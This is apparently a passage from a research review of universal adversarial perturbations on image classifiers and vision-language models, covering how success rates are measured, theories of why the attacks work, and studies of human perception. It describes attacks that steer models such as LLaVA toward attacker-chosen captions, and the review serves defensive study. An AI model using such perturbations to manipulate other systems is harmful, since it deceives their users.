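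The same patterns also affect vision-language models that use a CLIP-type encoder to read pictures. For targeted patterns, Huang and colleagues compared the models' captions with the attacker's sentence using BLEU-4, which measures the overlap in word sequences on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The average scores were between about 10 and 18, which does not support their statement that the captions closely match the sentence. The patterns seem to convey an object better than a sentence, and a caption can get a low score and still contain the object the attacker wanted. When the target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, LLaVA, one of the models tested, described a shark flying over a city. When the target was a threat to destroy the user's belongings, it described a cityscape with luggage.

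Other recent attacks target a wider range of models. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a single public CLIP model and unrelated public pictures to compute targeted patterns for ordinary classifiers, and achieved success rates of up to 85.1% on ImageNet models. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) designed patterns for models that take several pictures as input at once, where the attacker may control only some of the pictures.

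Current kinds of image model are therefore still vulnerable to universal perturbations. It is harder to say whether they have become more or less vulnerable since 2016, because none of these tests repeats the original one, in which the pattern was computed and tested on the same network at a limit of 10 out of 255. Training a model to resist perturbations can make it much less vulnerable. Two CLIP encoders that other researchers had trained to resist L∞ perturbations lost an average of only 7% and 13% of their accuracy to the patterns of Huang and colleagues.

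### How to judge a reported success rate

A universal attack should be tested on images that were not used to compute the pattern. With 10,000 training images, the success rate differed little between training and unseen images, but a pattern computed from a few hundred can work much better on those images than on others. Progress measured on a small batch is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues show an example run in which the misclassification score rose from 0.5156 to 0.5469 over 64 generations. These scores match 33 and 35 images out of 64, so if the batch held 64 images, the improvement was two images.

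The fooling rate can't replace the targeted rate because it shows very little about whether the attacker can choose which object the classifier reports. On AlexNet, the "sea lion" pattern had a fooling rate of 90.5% and a targeted rate of 49.4%, so about two pictures in five got a wrong label other than "sea lion".

Testing only one target can also mislead, because some objects are evidently much harder to fake than others. "Sea lion" reached 82.8% on VGG-16, but the average over eight targets was about 74% when Zhang and colleagues trained the patterns on VOC or Places365. On VGG-19, the patterns trained on Places365 averaged 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between targets.

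The clean error rate, the share of pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack, affects several of these measures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count changed labels, while Zhang and colleagues, like Akhtar and colleagues, define the fooling ratio as the share of wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues compare their untargeted rate of 94.3% on VGG-16 with the 78.3% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported in 2016. If Zhang and colleagues followed their own definition, part of that gap may come from the change of measure.

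The same attack on GoogLeNet can be reported with very different numbers. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the network misclassified 30.2% of ImageNet pictures before the attack. Suppose the "sea lion" pattern raises this to 73.0%, the figure that Zhang and colleagues report as the fooling rate. Accuracy then falls from 69.8% to 27.0%. This can be reported as a misclassification rate of 73%, a loss of 43 percentage points in accuracy, or a loss of 61% of the original accuracy, the form Huang and colleagues use. Readers need the clean error rate to convert between these figures.

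A targeted success rate also needs a baseline, because some pictures already show the target class. On ImageNet, only about one picture in a thousand does, so the effect is negligible. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a tenth of the pictures do, and a tester should leave them out. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the attacker's sentence as an extra class that no picture belongs to.

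The success rate also depends on the kind of picture. The targeted patterns of Huang and colleagues succeeded on 99.8% of pictures from CIFAR-100 but on 79.6% from Food-101, although the two datasets have almost the same number of classes. CIFAR-100 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to 224 pixels leaves them blurred, with little fine detail to interfere with the pattern. This probably explains much of the difference. A success rate near 100% on such small pictures is therefore weak evidence that the method works as well on ordinary photographs.

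## What the learned pattern contains and why it outweighs the picture

A universal perturbation limited to 10 steps out of 255 is much fainter than the photograph beneath it, yet one such pattern made VGG-16 label about 83% of photographs "sea lion". Zhang and colleagues, who computed it, argue that the network responds to the pattern as the object and to the photograph as background noise. Other researchers have since found visible pieces of the target in universal patterns. Researchers agree less about why networks respond so strongly to such faint signals.

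### Comparing three sets of logits

The test uses three inputs: a photograph, a pattern and the sum of the two. An ImageNet network returns a list of 1,000 logits for each. Zhang and colleagues compare the lists using the Pearson correlation coefficient,

r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y),

which is the covariance of two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the lists rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls. If the logits of the sum follow the pattern's logits more closely than the photograph's, the pattern counts as the dominant input.

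Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog logits of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and ostrich. It gives the pattern alone logits of 1, 2 and 6, and the sum of the two images logits of 2, 2 and 7. The sum's logits have a correlation of 0.98 with the pattern's logits and −0.76 with the photograph's, so the pattern dominates.

Zhang and colleagues first checked the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one pair, VGG-19 labelled the sum "wood rabbit", the label it gave to one of the two photographs. The sum's logits had a correlation of 0.88 with that photograph's logits and 0.19 with the other's. Among 1,000 random pairs, the sum kept the label of one of its photographs in 445 cases, and in 96% of these, that photograph's logits also had the higher correlation with the sum's. The researchers also added random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 steps out of 255 to a photograph.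 The noisy version's logits had a correlation of 0.91 with the original photograph's logits and a low correlation with the noise's.

With a universal "sea lion" pattern, the photograph's correlation with the sum was instead close to zero, as the noise's had been, and the pattern's correlation was higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal pattern contains its own features, which the network recognises whatever the picture underneath.

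A perturbation computed for a single photograph gave a different result. When the researchers used PGD to turn the same photograph into a "sea lion", the label changed, but the altered picture's logits still followed the original photograph's and correlated only weakly with the perturbation's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a perturbation forms the features of a sea lion only in combination with the picture it was computed for. They acknowledge that this breaks their method's assumption that the two inputs are independent.

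The correlation is a limited measure because it gives all 1,000 logits equal weight, while the label depends only on the highest. If an attack raises one average logit by ten standard deviations and leaves the other 999 alone, the correlation with the original list is still about 0.95, even though that class will probably now be the highest. A high correlation with the photograph's logits therefore does not show that the photograph determines the label. A correlation near zero is stronger evidence, because it requires the whole list to change. The main demonstration uses one photograph and one target on VGG-19.

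The picture matters so little partly because the algorithm that computes a universal pattern tries it on thousands of different pictures. A change that many of them cancel out raises the target's logit little on average, so the changes that remain are those that raise it on almost any picture. These changes can be faint because, as in the linear argument, many small changes that push a logit the same way add up.

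### Untargeted patterns settle on a few classes

In the 2016 experiments, most of the altered images received one of a few labels, even though the attacker set no target and hundreds of classes were possible. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) go further in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* and say that untargeted patterns generally push most images towards a single class.

The untargeted loss that Zhang and colleagues use shows how this can happen. It lowers the true class's logit and raises the highest other logit, so each picture in a batch pulls the update toward whichever wrong class is currently its strongest. If that class is "teapot" for five of 32 pictures and a different class for each of the other 27, the average gradient favours "teapot" over any other wrong class. After the next step, "teapot" may be the strongest wrong class for a few more pictures, which then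 pull the update toward it too. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave the algorithm free to find a dominant class in this way.

This freedom helps much more on some networks than on others. On GoogLeNet, the fooling rate was 73.0% for the "sea lion" pattern and 88.9% for an untargeted one. On VGG-16, the rates were 93.5% and 94.3%. Some of the gain may come from the untargeted loss also lowering the true class's logit. In the correlation test, the untargeted pattern still outweighed the photograph, but by less than the targeted one did.

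A tester who reports a fooling rate for an untargeted pattern should therefore also list the labels the classifier assigned. If most images got the same label, the attack makes the classifier report one object for almost any image, although the attacker didn't choose which.

### Visible pieces of the target

Park and colleagues examined targeted patterns for a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, such as birds, cars and fungi. They limited each pattern to an L2 norm of 6.0, which changes each value of a 224×224 colour image by about 4 steps out of 255 if spread evenly. When they magnified the patterns, they could make out heads of dogs and cats, birds, an insect, mushrooms, and the outlines of cars and trucks, but they could not recognise the target in perturbations computed for single images.

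Park and colleagues tested whether a network responds to these shapes or to something else in the pattern. They cut 64 random squares of 80×80 pixels from a pattern and measured how often each square alone produced the target label. Before measuring, they scaled up the weaker squares so that a square's success would not simply reflect larger changes. The squares with the highest success rates also looked most like the target. The researchers judged this resemblance by eye, and a blind test with other people would be stronger evidence.

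The rest of the pattern also contributes. An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so even the areas with no recognisable shape contain changes of full size. When Park and colleagues erased these areas or replaced them with copies of the most effective squares, the success rate fell.

They then tested whether a pattern has to be in exactly the right position to work. They computed perturbations for 256 single images, shifted each one horizontally or vertically, with pixels wrapping around to the opposite edge, and added it back to its own image. Once the shift exceeded eight pixels, the success rate dropped to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Universal patterns of the same size still worked on a fair number of images after larger shifts.

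There is a simple argument for why universal patterns should tolerate shifts. Let T be a shift and δ a universal pattern:

1. A shifted photograph is still an ordinary photograph, so δ should usually work on T(x) as well as on x.
2. A network that largely ignores position should give T(x) + δ the same label after the whole altered image is shifted back.
3. Shifting it back gives x + T⁻¹(δ), so the shifted pattern T⁻¹(δ) should work on the original photograph.

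Step 1 fails for a perturbation that fits only one image. The argument doesn't depend on what the pattern looks like, so tolerance to shifts is not in itself evidence that the pattern contains an object. The test with the squares is better evidence.

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that five universal patterns for GoogLeNet were almost at right angles to one another and took this as a sign that many different patterns exist. Park and colleagues question whether a pixel-by-pixel comparison can show this. When they computed several patterns for "feline", the patterns looked alike, and a penalty for similarity mostly moved the same shapes to other places. Two patterns can therefore contain the same cat's head in different positions and have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. Park and colleagues studied targeted patterns, whereas the 2016 patterns were untargeted, so the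 earlier patterns may still have differed in content.

### The non-robust-features argument

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn to rely on faint signals because these signals predict the label. This would explain why a network treats a faint trace of a bird's head as a bird.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. For example, if y · f(x) averages 0.6 for a feature that measures shape, and an attacker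 can lower that average by 0.1, the feature is robust because the average is still 0.5. A texture feature with an average of 0.3 is non-robust if the attacker can lower it by 0.5, since the average is then −0.2 and the feature indicates the wrong class.

The argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary photographs contain useful features that a small perturbation can reverse.
2. Standard training rewards a feature only for helping to predict the label, so networks learn non-robust features as readily as robust ones.
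3. An attacker can reverse the non-robust features while barely changing the robust ones, so the label changes but people still see the original object.
4. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation computed on one network often works on another.

If these premises hold, adversarial examples are a consequence of useful signals in the data. They do not require a fault in any particular network. The second premise follows from the standard loss, which makes no distinction between the two kinds of feature. The first needs evidence, and Ilyas and colleagues tested it with a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

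1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Use a standard network to compute a small perturbation that makes it report "cat".
3. Store the altered image under the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

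In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "cat". The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

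A network that learned to recognise cats from images in which people see dogs must have used something in the perturbations. This is especially clear under the fixed rule, where a network that had learned from the visible animals would have called every dog in the test set a "cat" and scored below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10.

The fixed rule also answers much of Gabriel Goh's objection that even a small perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature. This leakage could account for some of the accuracy when labels are random, but under a fixed rule the robust features consistently point to the wrong class, so relying on them lowers accuracy.

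A companion experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on perturbed images computed against it as it learned, and used it to rebuild the training set so that only the features it used would predict the label. They reported that an ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images had good robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Filtering the data this way is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and Crawford and colleagues found signs that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features.

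### What universal patterns teach a new network

Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with universal patterns and found that a new network learned less from them than from perturbations computed for single images. This was so even though a universal pattern can contain a visible bird's head, while a single-image perturbation looks like static. The new network reached 23.2% accuracy on unaltered test images with universal patterns, compared with 74.5% with single-image perturbations. The gap was similar under an L∞ budget of 8/255 (26.5% against 78.7%) and on CIFAR-10 (23.3% against 64.3%).

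Guessing would give 10%, so the network learned something from the universal patterns, though not much. Because the score is so low, leakage from robust features could explain a larger share of it. To test this, Park and colleagues changed the labels by a fixed rule, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. The L∞ result fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, which is still above chance, so some of the useful signal must come from non-robust features.

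To see where the loss occurs, they varied the number of images that share a pattern.

| Images sharing one pattern | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The drop in accuracy does not seem to come from two images having to split the budget when they share a pattern. When Park and colleagues halved the budget of perturbations for single images, accuracy was 76.6%, no lower than with the full budget. They also restricted each pattern to images from a single class, so that it had fewer kinds of background to work against, but this raised accuracy only from 23.2% to 23.9%.

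Recognisable shapes appear only when about 64 or more images share a pattern, and by then most of the useful signal is gone. A lack of variety may explain the loss. A universal pattern can use only cues that work on nearly every picture, and a network trained on similar heads learns little about birds in general. Using more patterns improved accuracy only marginally, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because different patterns for the same target tend to look alike.

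The experiment measures what a new network can learn from a pattern, not how strongly the pattern affects the network it was made for. A simple cue can change the original network's answer on most pictures even if a new network learns little from it.

### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

Preetum Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 by constructing adversarial examples that do not use shared features. His attack aims to make the attacked network output the target class while a group of networks trained in the same way still output the original class. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such images. Networks trained on them scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with a fixed rule, so they had learned essentially nothing. With ordinary adversarial examples, the scores were 62.0% and 33.4%.

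Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and reply that their argument does not exclude other causes. Attackers can exploit non-robust features as long as networks use them.

It was unclear how many ordinary attacks rely on each weakness. To find out, Crawford and colleagues train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. For each adversarial example, they compare the copies' average output before and after the perturbation, and divide the difference by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of object would, while a value near 0 means that it exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

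The table shows the share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.1.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At 8/255, the budget most often used in tests, almost none of the successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs by this measure. Bugs were common only at very small budgets. On the adversarially trained network, bugs still made up more than a third of successful attacks at 8/255.

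Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied the same flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples that they had used on the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for those made with Nakkiran's method. Of the latter, 85.7% returned to the label of the original image.

Another result suggests that the two weaknesses have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low even if its parameters change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest perturbation that changed the features the copies shared was still about 3/255, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with about 13/255 for an adversarially trained one.

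The measure depends on treating a feature as something that all copies of a network learn. An attack on a useful cue that only one copy learned would therefore count as a bug, and a flaw common to every copy would count as a feature. Crawford and colleagues expect most examples to fall between pure bug and pure feature.

Universal patterns do not clearly belong to either group. Park and colleagues found that they worked less often on an independently trained ResNet-18 than perturbations made for single images did. By this measure, they would be closer to bugs. But they contain visible pieces of the target and keep working after shifts, while the known bugs stop working after small changes to the image.

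### Features that depend on the kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether a signal should count as a useful feature if only one kind of training can use it. They built training sets in which only non-robust features predicted the label, and others in which only robust features did. They trained networks in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used only the pictures, with networks learning to match altered versions of the same picture, fill in hidden parts, or remove noise. To test what each network had learned, they added a simple linear classifier to it.

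Li and colleagues express each accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with natural pictures, and score each type of feature by its lowest result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. When training used labels, non-robust features reached 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet, but with the method that removes noise they reached 0.141. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

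The results show that training without labels makes little use of these signals, but the signals may still predict the class. Each altered picture combines a faint signal for one class with a clearly visible image of something else. Without labels, nothing in training favors the faint signal, so the method may learn the visible content instead. The distinction between unused and unpredictive signals matters little to someone attacking an ordinary classifier, because that classifier was trained with labels.

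### Faint parts of visible objects

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that non-robust features look like noise because people see them out of context. A network may have learned to respond to a small part of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The part predicts "dog" because it appears with the rest of the dog, but an attacker can add or remove it without changing the larger shape. Alternatively, non-robust features may be accidental regularities in a dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise.

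To distinguish the two, Springer and colleagues trained a network on relabelled adversarial examples, so that only non-robust features could help it. They then tested it on images in which only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network would do no better than guessing. To control for leakage, they trained another network with labels changed by a fixed rule. The table gives the range of accuracies over four test sets, each built with a network trained to resist a different size of perturbation.

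| Dataset | Guessing | Random new labels | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.1% | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

All the scores are above chance, even for the networks trained with the fixed rule, whose robust features should have lowered their scores below chance. The evidence is much stronger on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, than on CIFAR-10, where the control scored at most 4.3 percentage points above chance.

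The test also assumes that the researchers removed all separate non-robust features from the test images. Crawford and colleagues found that images built in nearly the same way still contain non-robust features. If these were independent of the visible object, a network could score above chance without any connection between robust and non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues favour the explanation that robust features are made up of many non-robust ones, which agrees with Springer and colleagues.

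This account fits the universal patterns better than the idea of meaningless regularities. When Park and colleagues multiplied a pattern computed on an ordinary network by increasing factors, its success rate on that network rose, but it had no effect on an adversarially trained network at any strength. The pattern therefore seems to work mainly through non-robust features. People can still see part of a bird in it, so non-robust features can be recognisable.

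### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores features. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, and a common theory treats every feature as a direction in the space these numbers define. In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can store more than n features if it lets their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition works well as long as only a few features are active in any one image.

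The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature becomes active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too. Networks can learn to suppress these false signals by subtracting a fixed amount from each feature. Suppose the direction for "ostrich" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 other features, and the network subtracts 0.5. An ordinary picture that fully activates three of those features produces interference of 0.3, which the subtraction removes. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.2 produces 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0. Subtraction leaves 0.5, so the network responds as if part of an ostrich were there. The attacker can repeat this at every layer.

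The theory explains why perturbations for single images look like static, because the attacker activates many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. It can also accommodate the relabelling experiment, because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful. Recognisable universal patterns are harder to explain by interference alone, since there is no obvious reason why activating 50 unrelated features should produce the shape of a bird's head.

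Gorton and Lewis tested the theory on toy models, which are trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues introduced models of this kind in 2022. They are useful because researchers know every feature and can measure superposition exactly.

In one experiment, Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active in the data. When features were active less often, the models represented more of them and became more vulnerable to small perturbations, except that vulnerability dipped when the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. The result is causal evidence because the researchers set the feature frequency themselves, but changing it also altered the data on which they measured vulnerability. They argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it.

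They also tested the reverse direction by adversarially training the toy models. This reduced superposition compared with ordinary training on the same data. In the examples they examined closely, the average interference between features was about half as large. Some of the adversarially trained models were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so robustness does not depend only on the total amount of superposition.

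Evidence from real image classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. Nobody can count the features in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features at a time. More superposition should make the rebuilt output less accurate. The autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' outputs more accurately, as the theory predicts.

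In a real classifier, then, robustness goes together with a sign of lower superposition, but this doesn't show that superposition makes the classifier vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of anything other than lower superposition that would make a layer's outputs easier to rebuild. But adversarial training might make those outputs vary together more closely, so that a few features describe them well however much the features overlap. A direct test would change superposition in a real network and then measure its robustness, but Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing that.

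## Whether people notice the change

Researchers often call adversarial perturbations "imperceptible", a word that can stand for any of three claims:

- The norm of the perturbation is small.
- People cannot tell that someone has altered the picture.
- People still name the same object as before.

A perturbation can have a small norm, go unnoticed by people, or leave the image recognizable to them, and each of these can be true without the others. An MNIST digit altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25 looks plainly wrong, but people can still read it. Some of Borji's altered photographs met none of the three conditions, although the model kept its original label. The norm can be calculated, but the other two conditions have to be tested with people.

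*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring visibility, includes both claims about people in a definition that covers unrestricted adversarial examples. These have no norm limit on the pixel changes and may, for instance, recolour a wall. Under the definition, most people must give the altered picture the same label as the original, and the model must give it a different one. People's average rating of how modified the altered pictures look must also be within a stated tolerance of their average rating for real photographs.

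This last condition compares altered pictures with photographs in general. A picture of a blue wall recolored green can meet it, although anyone who sees both versions will notice the difference. The condition suits an attacker who submits a picture nobody has seen before. If other people have the original, the attacker needs a change they won't notice when they compare the two.

### Why equal norms can look different

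Two perturbations with the same L∞ and L2 norms can look different. Adding 8 to every value of a colour photograph, on the 0–255 scale, makes it look like the same scene with a slightly longer exposure. Adding or subtracting 8 at random for each value makes it look grainy, especially in the sky. The two perturbations have equal norms as long as no value hits the limits of the scale.

Texture hides grain because the eye is less sensitive to small variations where the picture already varies a lot. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, an attack that hides a patch inside a photograph, use a formula for this:

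sensitivity = 1 / (√(min(σₓ, σᵧ)) + λ).

Here σₓ and σᵧ measure how much neighbouring pixels vary along the row and along the column, and λ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the smaller variation is 0.01 in a patch of sky and 0.16 in a dog's fur, the sensitivities are about 10 and 2.5. By this formula, a change of 8 steps in the sky is as visible as a change of 32 steps in the fur. Using the smaller of the two variations makes changes at edges count as more visible. At a horizon, for example, brightness jumps from one row to the next but barely changes along the row, so the smaller variation is low and the sensitivity is high.

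People are also much more tolerant of a change in brightness than of a change in hue. An orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 50 becomes a lighter orange at 220, 110 and 55, but turns red at 220, 80 and 70. The largest change to any channel is 20 steps in both cases, but people are more likely to notice the second. The sign step in PGD moves each colour channel separately, so it tends to produce coloured speckle.

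Display size changes what people can see in the same image file. Human vision is most sensitive to patterns that repeat a few times per degree of the visual field, and much less sensitive to very fine ones. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel repeats 112 times across a picture 224 pixels wide. From 57 cm away, where one centimetre covers about one degree, the pattern repeats about 22 times per degree if the picture is 5 cm wide. If the picture is enlarged to 20 cm, the pattern repeats fewer than 6 times per degree and is much easier to see.

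Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, compared four attacks with the same L∞ budget of 16/255. Each of ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. The middle column converts the paper's L1 figures, which are consistent with the budget only if they are averages per pixel value.

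| Attack | Average change, in steps of 255 | Share of pictures picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 13.8 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.7 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 7.7 | 30% |

SSA-CWA changed the pixels more than AnyAttack on average, yet people picked its pictures as altered far less often. So neither the largest nor the average pixel change predicts which alterations people notice. The researchers told participants that half of the 40 pictures were altered, when all of them were. Picking 20 out of 40 forces the average to 50%, so the percentages only rank the attacks against one another.

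### What perceptual measures add

A perceptual measure estimates how different the original and altered pictures look. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and gives 1 for identical pictures. It can give different scores to a uniform brightening and to grain, even when both changes have the same norm.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both pictures through a neural network trained to recognise images and compares the network's responses at each position in several layers. It then adds up the differences, using weights fitted to human judgements of which of two distorted pictures looks closer to an original. A score of 0 means the network responds identically to both pictures. The early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, so LPIPS can take account of context that a pixel-by-pixel norm ignores.

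An attacker can add either measure to the loss as a penalty, which pushes the changes towards places where they affect the score less. A good score is then weaker evidence that people won't notice the changes. LPIPS is especially vulnerable because it is itself a neural network, so an attacker who has its parameters can follow the gradient to lower the score, even if the changes become no harder to see.

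### People who know that something may be wrong

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people recruited through Prolific. They first showed each person a clean picture beside one altered at 8/255, then another clean picture beside one altered at 1/255, to make clear that some changes are hard to see. Each person then judged 50 pictures of birds, each 224 pixels wide. The set contained five versions of ten photographs, one clean and the others altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

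People almost always missed the changes at 1/255. From 4/255 they flagged most of the altered pictures, and at 8/255 they flagged over 80%. The paper plots how often people flagged the clean versions but doesn't give the number in the text. That number matters because four in five pictures were altered, and someone who called every picture altered would have flagged 100% of the altered ones at every perturbation size. The rise from 1/255 to 8/255 is better evidence that people saw something. It probably helped that everyone saw each bird five times and could compare the versions from memory.

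Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks, and that smaller ones are more dangerous. Their classifier tests support the second point. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same birds fell from 73.7% accuracy to 0.15% at 1/255, so an attacker doesn't need a visible perturbation to fool it. A ResNet-50 trained with one kind of adversarial training was still 44.0% accurate at 1/255, but only 5.6% at 8/255. Adversarial training can therefore lead an attacker to use larger perturbations, which people may notice.

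Zhao and colleagues found a much lower detection rate at the same budget. They showed ten groups of viewers 50 pictures in random order, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". The first two columns come from the study. The other two come from signal detection theory, the standard method for separating people's ability to see a change from their readiness to report one.

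| Budget | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Separation d′ | Accuracy with balanced caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 67% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 82% |

Signal detection theory assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of having been altered, and that the viewer flags it when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. If the impressions from clean and altered pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It equals z(share of altered pictures flagged) − z(share of clean pictures flagged), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A value of 0 means people are guessing.

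Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the pictures altered at 16/255 passed a check by people who were looking for changes, but these viewers were very cautious and flagged only one clean picture in 50. With the same eyesight and a threshold midway between the two curves, they would have classified about 82% of the pictures correctly at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255, where guessing gives 50%. The changes at 16/255 were therefore far from invisible, and even those at 8/255 could sometimes be seen. The calculation pools all the viewers, so it describes an average and not any one person.

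The two studies differ too much for their results at 8/255 to contradict each other. Redgrave and Czajka showed each photograph more than once and altered most of the pictures, both of which encourage people to flag more pictures as altered. The attacks also differ in how much of the 8/255 limit they use. M-Attack-V2 changed each pixel value by about 6 levels on average, whereas an attack that takes full sign steps can change most values by nearly 8.

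### Changes with no norm limit

Attackers who don't limit the norm of their perturbations often claim that people won't notice the changes because they look natural. Fazlija and colleagues tested this claim on six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. They collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people.

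Each person had to pass a colour-vision test and pick the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs. They then rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more pictures were included as attention checks. The pictures were chosen at random, so people did not normally see a photograph and its altered version together.

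| Attack | Method | Success against the model | Average rating, real | Average rating, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | recolours regions | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | recolours regions with colours from real scenes | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
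| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 |

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which counts an attack as imperceptible only if the data show that the two averages are within 0.2 points of each other. An ordinary significance test could not have shown that an attack is imperceptible, because it looks for a difference, and a study that is too small will miss one even if it exists. All six attacks failed the equivalence test by a wide margin. The gap was 1.1 points even for AdvPP.

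The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist perturbations of 4/255. Subtler changes might fool a network without that training, so the results are weak evidence of how noticeable attacks on such networks would be.

Fazlija and colleagues' figures suggest a trade-off between an attack's success against the model and its imperceptibility, although they report that the two do not correlate. Natural Color Fool succeeded most often and had the largest gap between real and altered pictures, while AdvPP succeeded least often and had the smallest. Across all six attacks, the rank correlation between success and the size of the gap is 0.71. Six attacks are too few to establish a trend, but these results do not support the claim that success and imperceptibility are unrelated.

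The researchers also did not ask people to name the object, so they did not test the first condition of their own definition. This omission matters most for ACA, whose images they describe as entirely new and only vaguely similar to the originals.

#### Do the measures agree with people?

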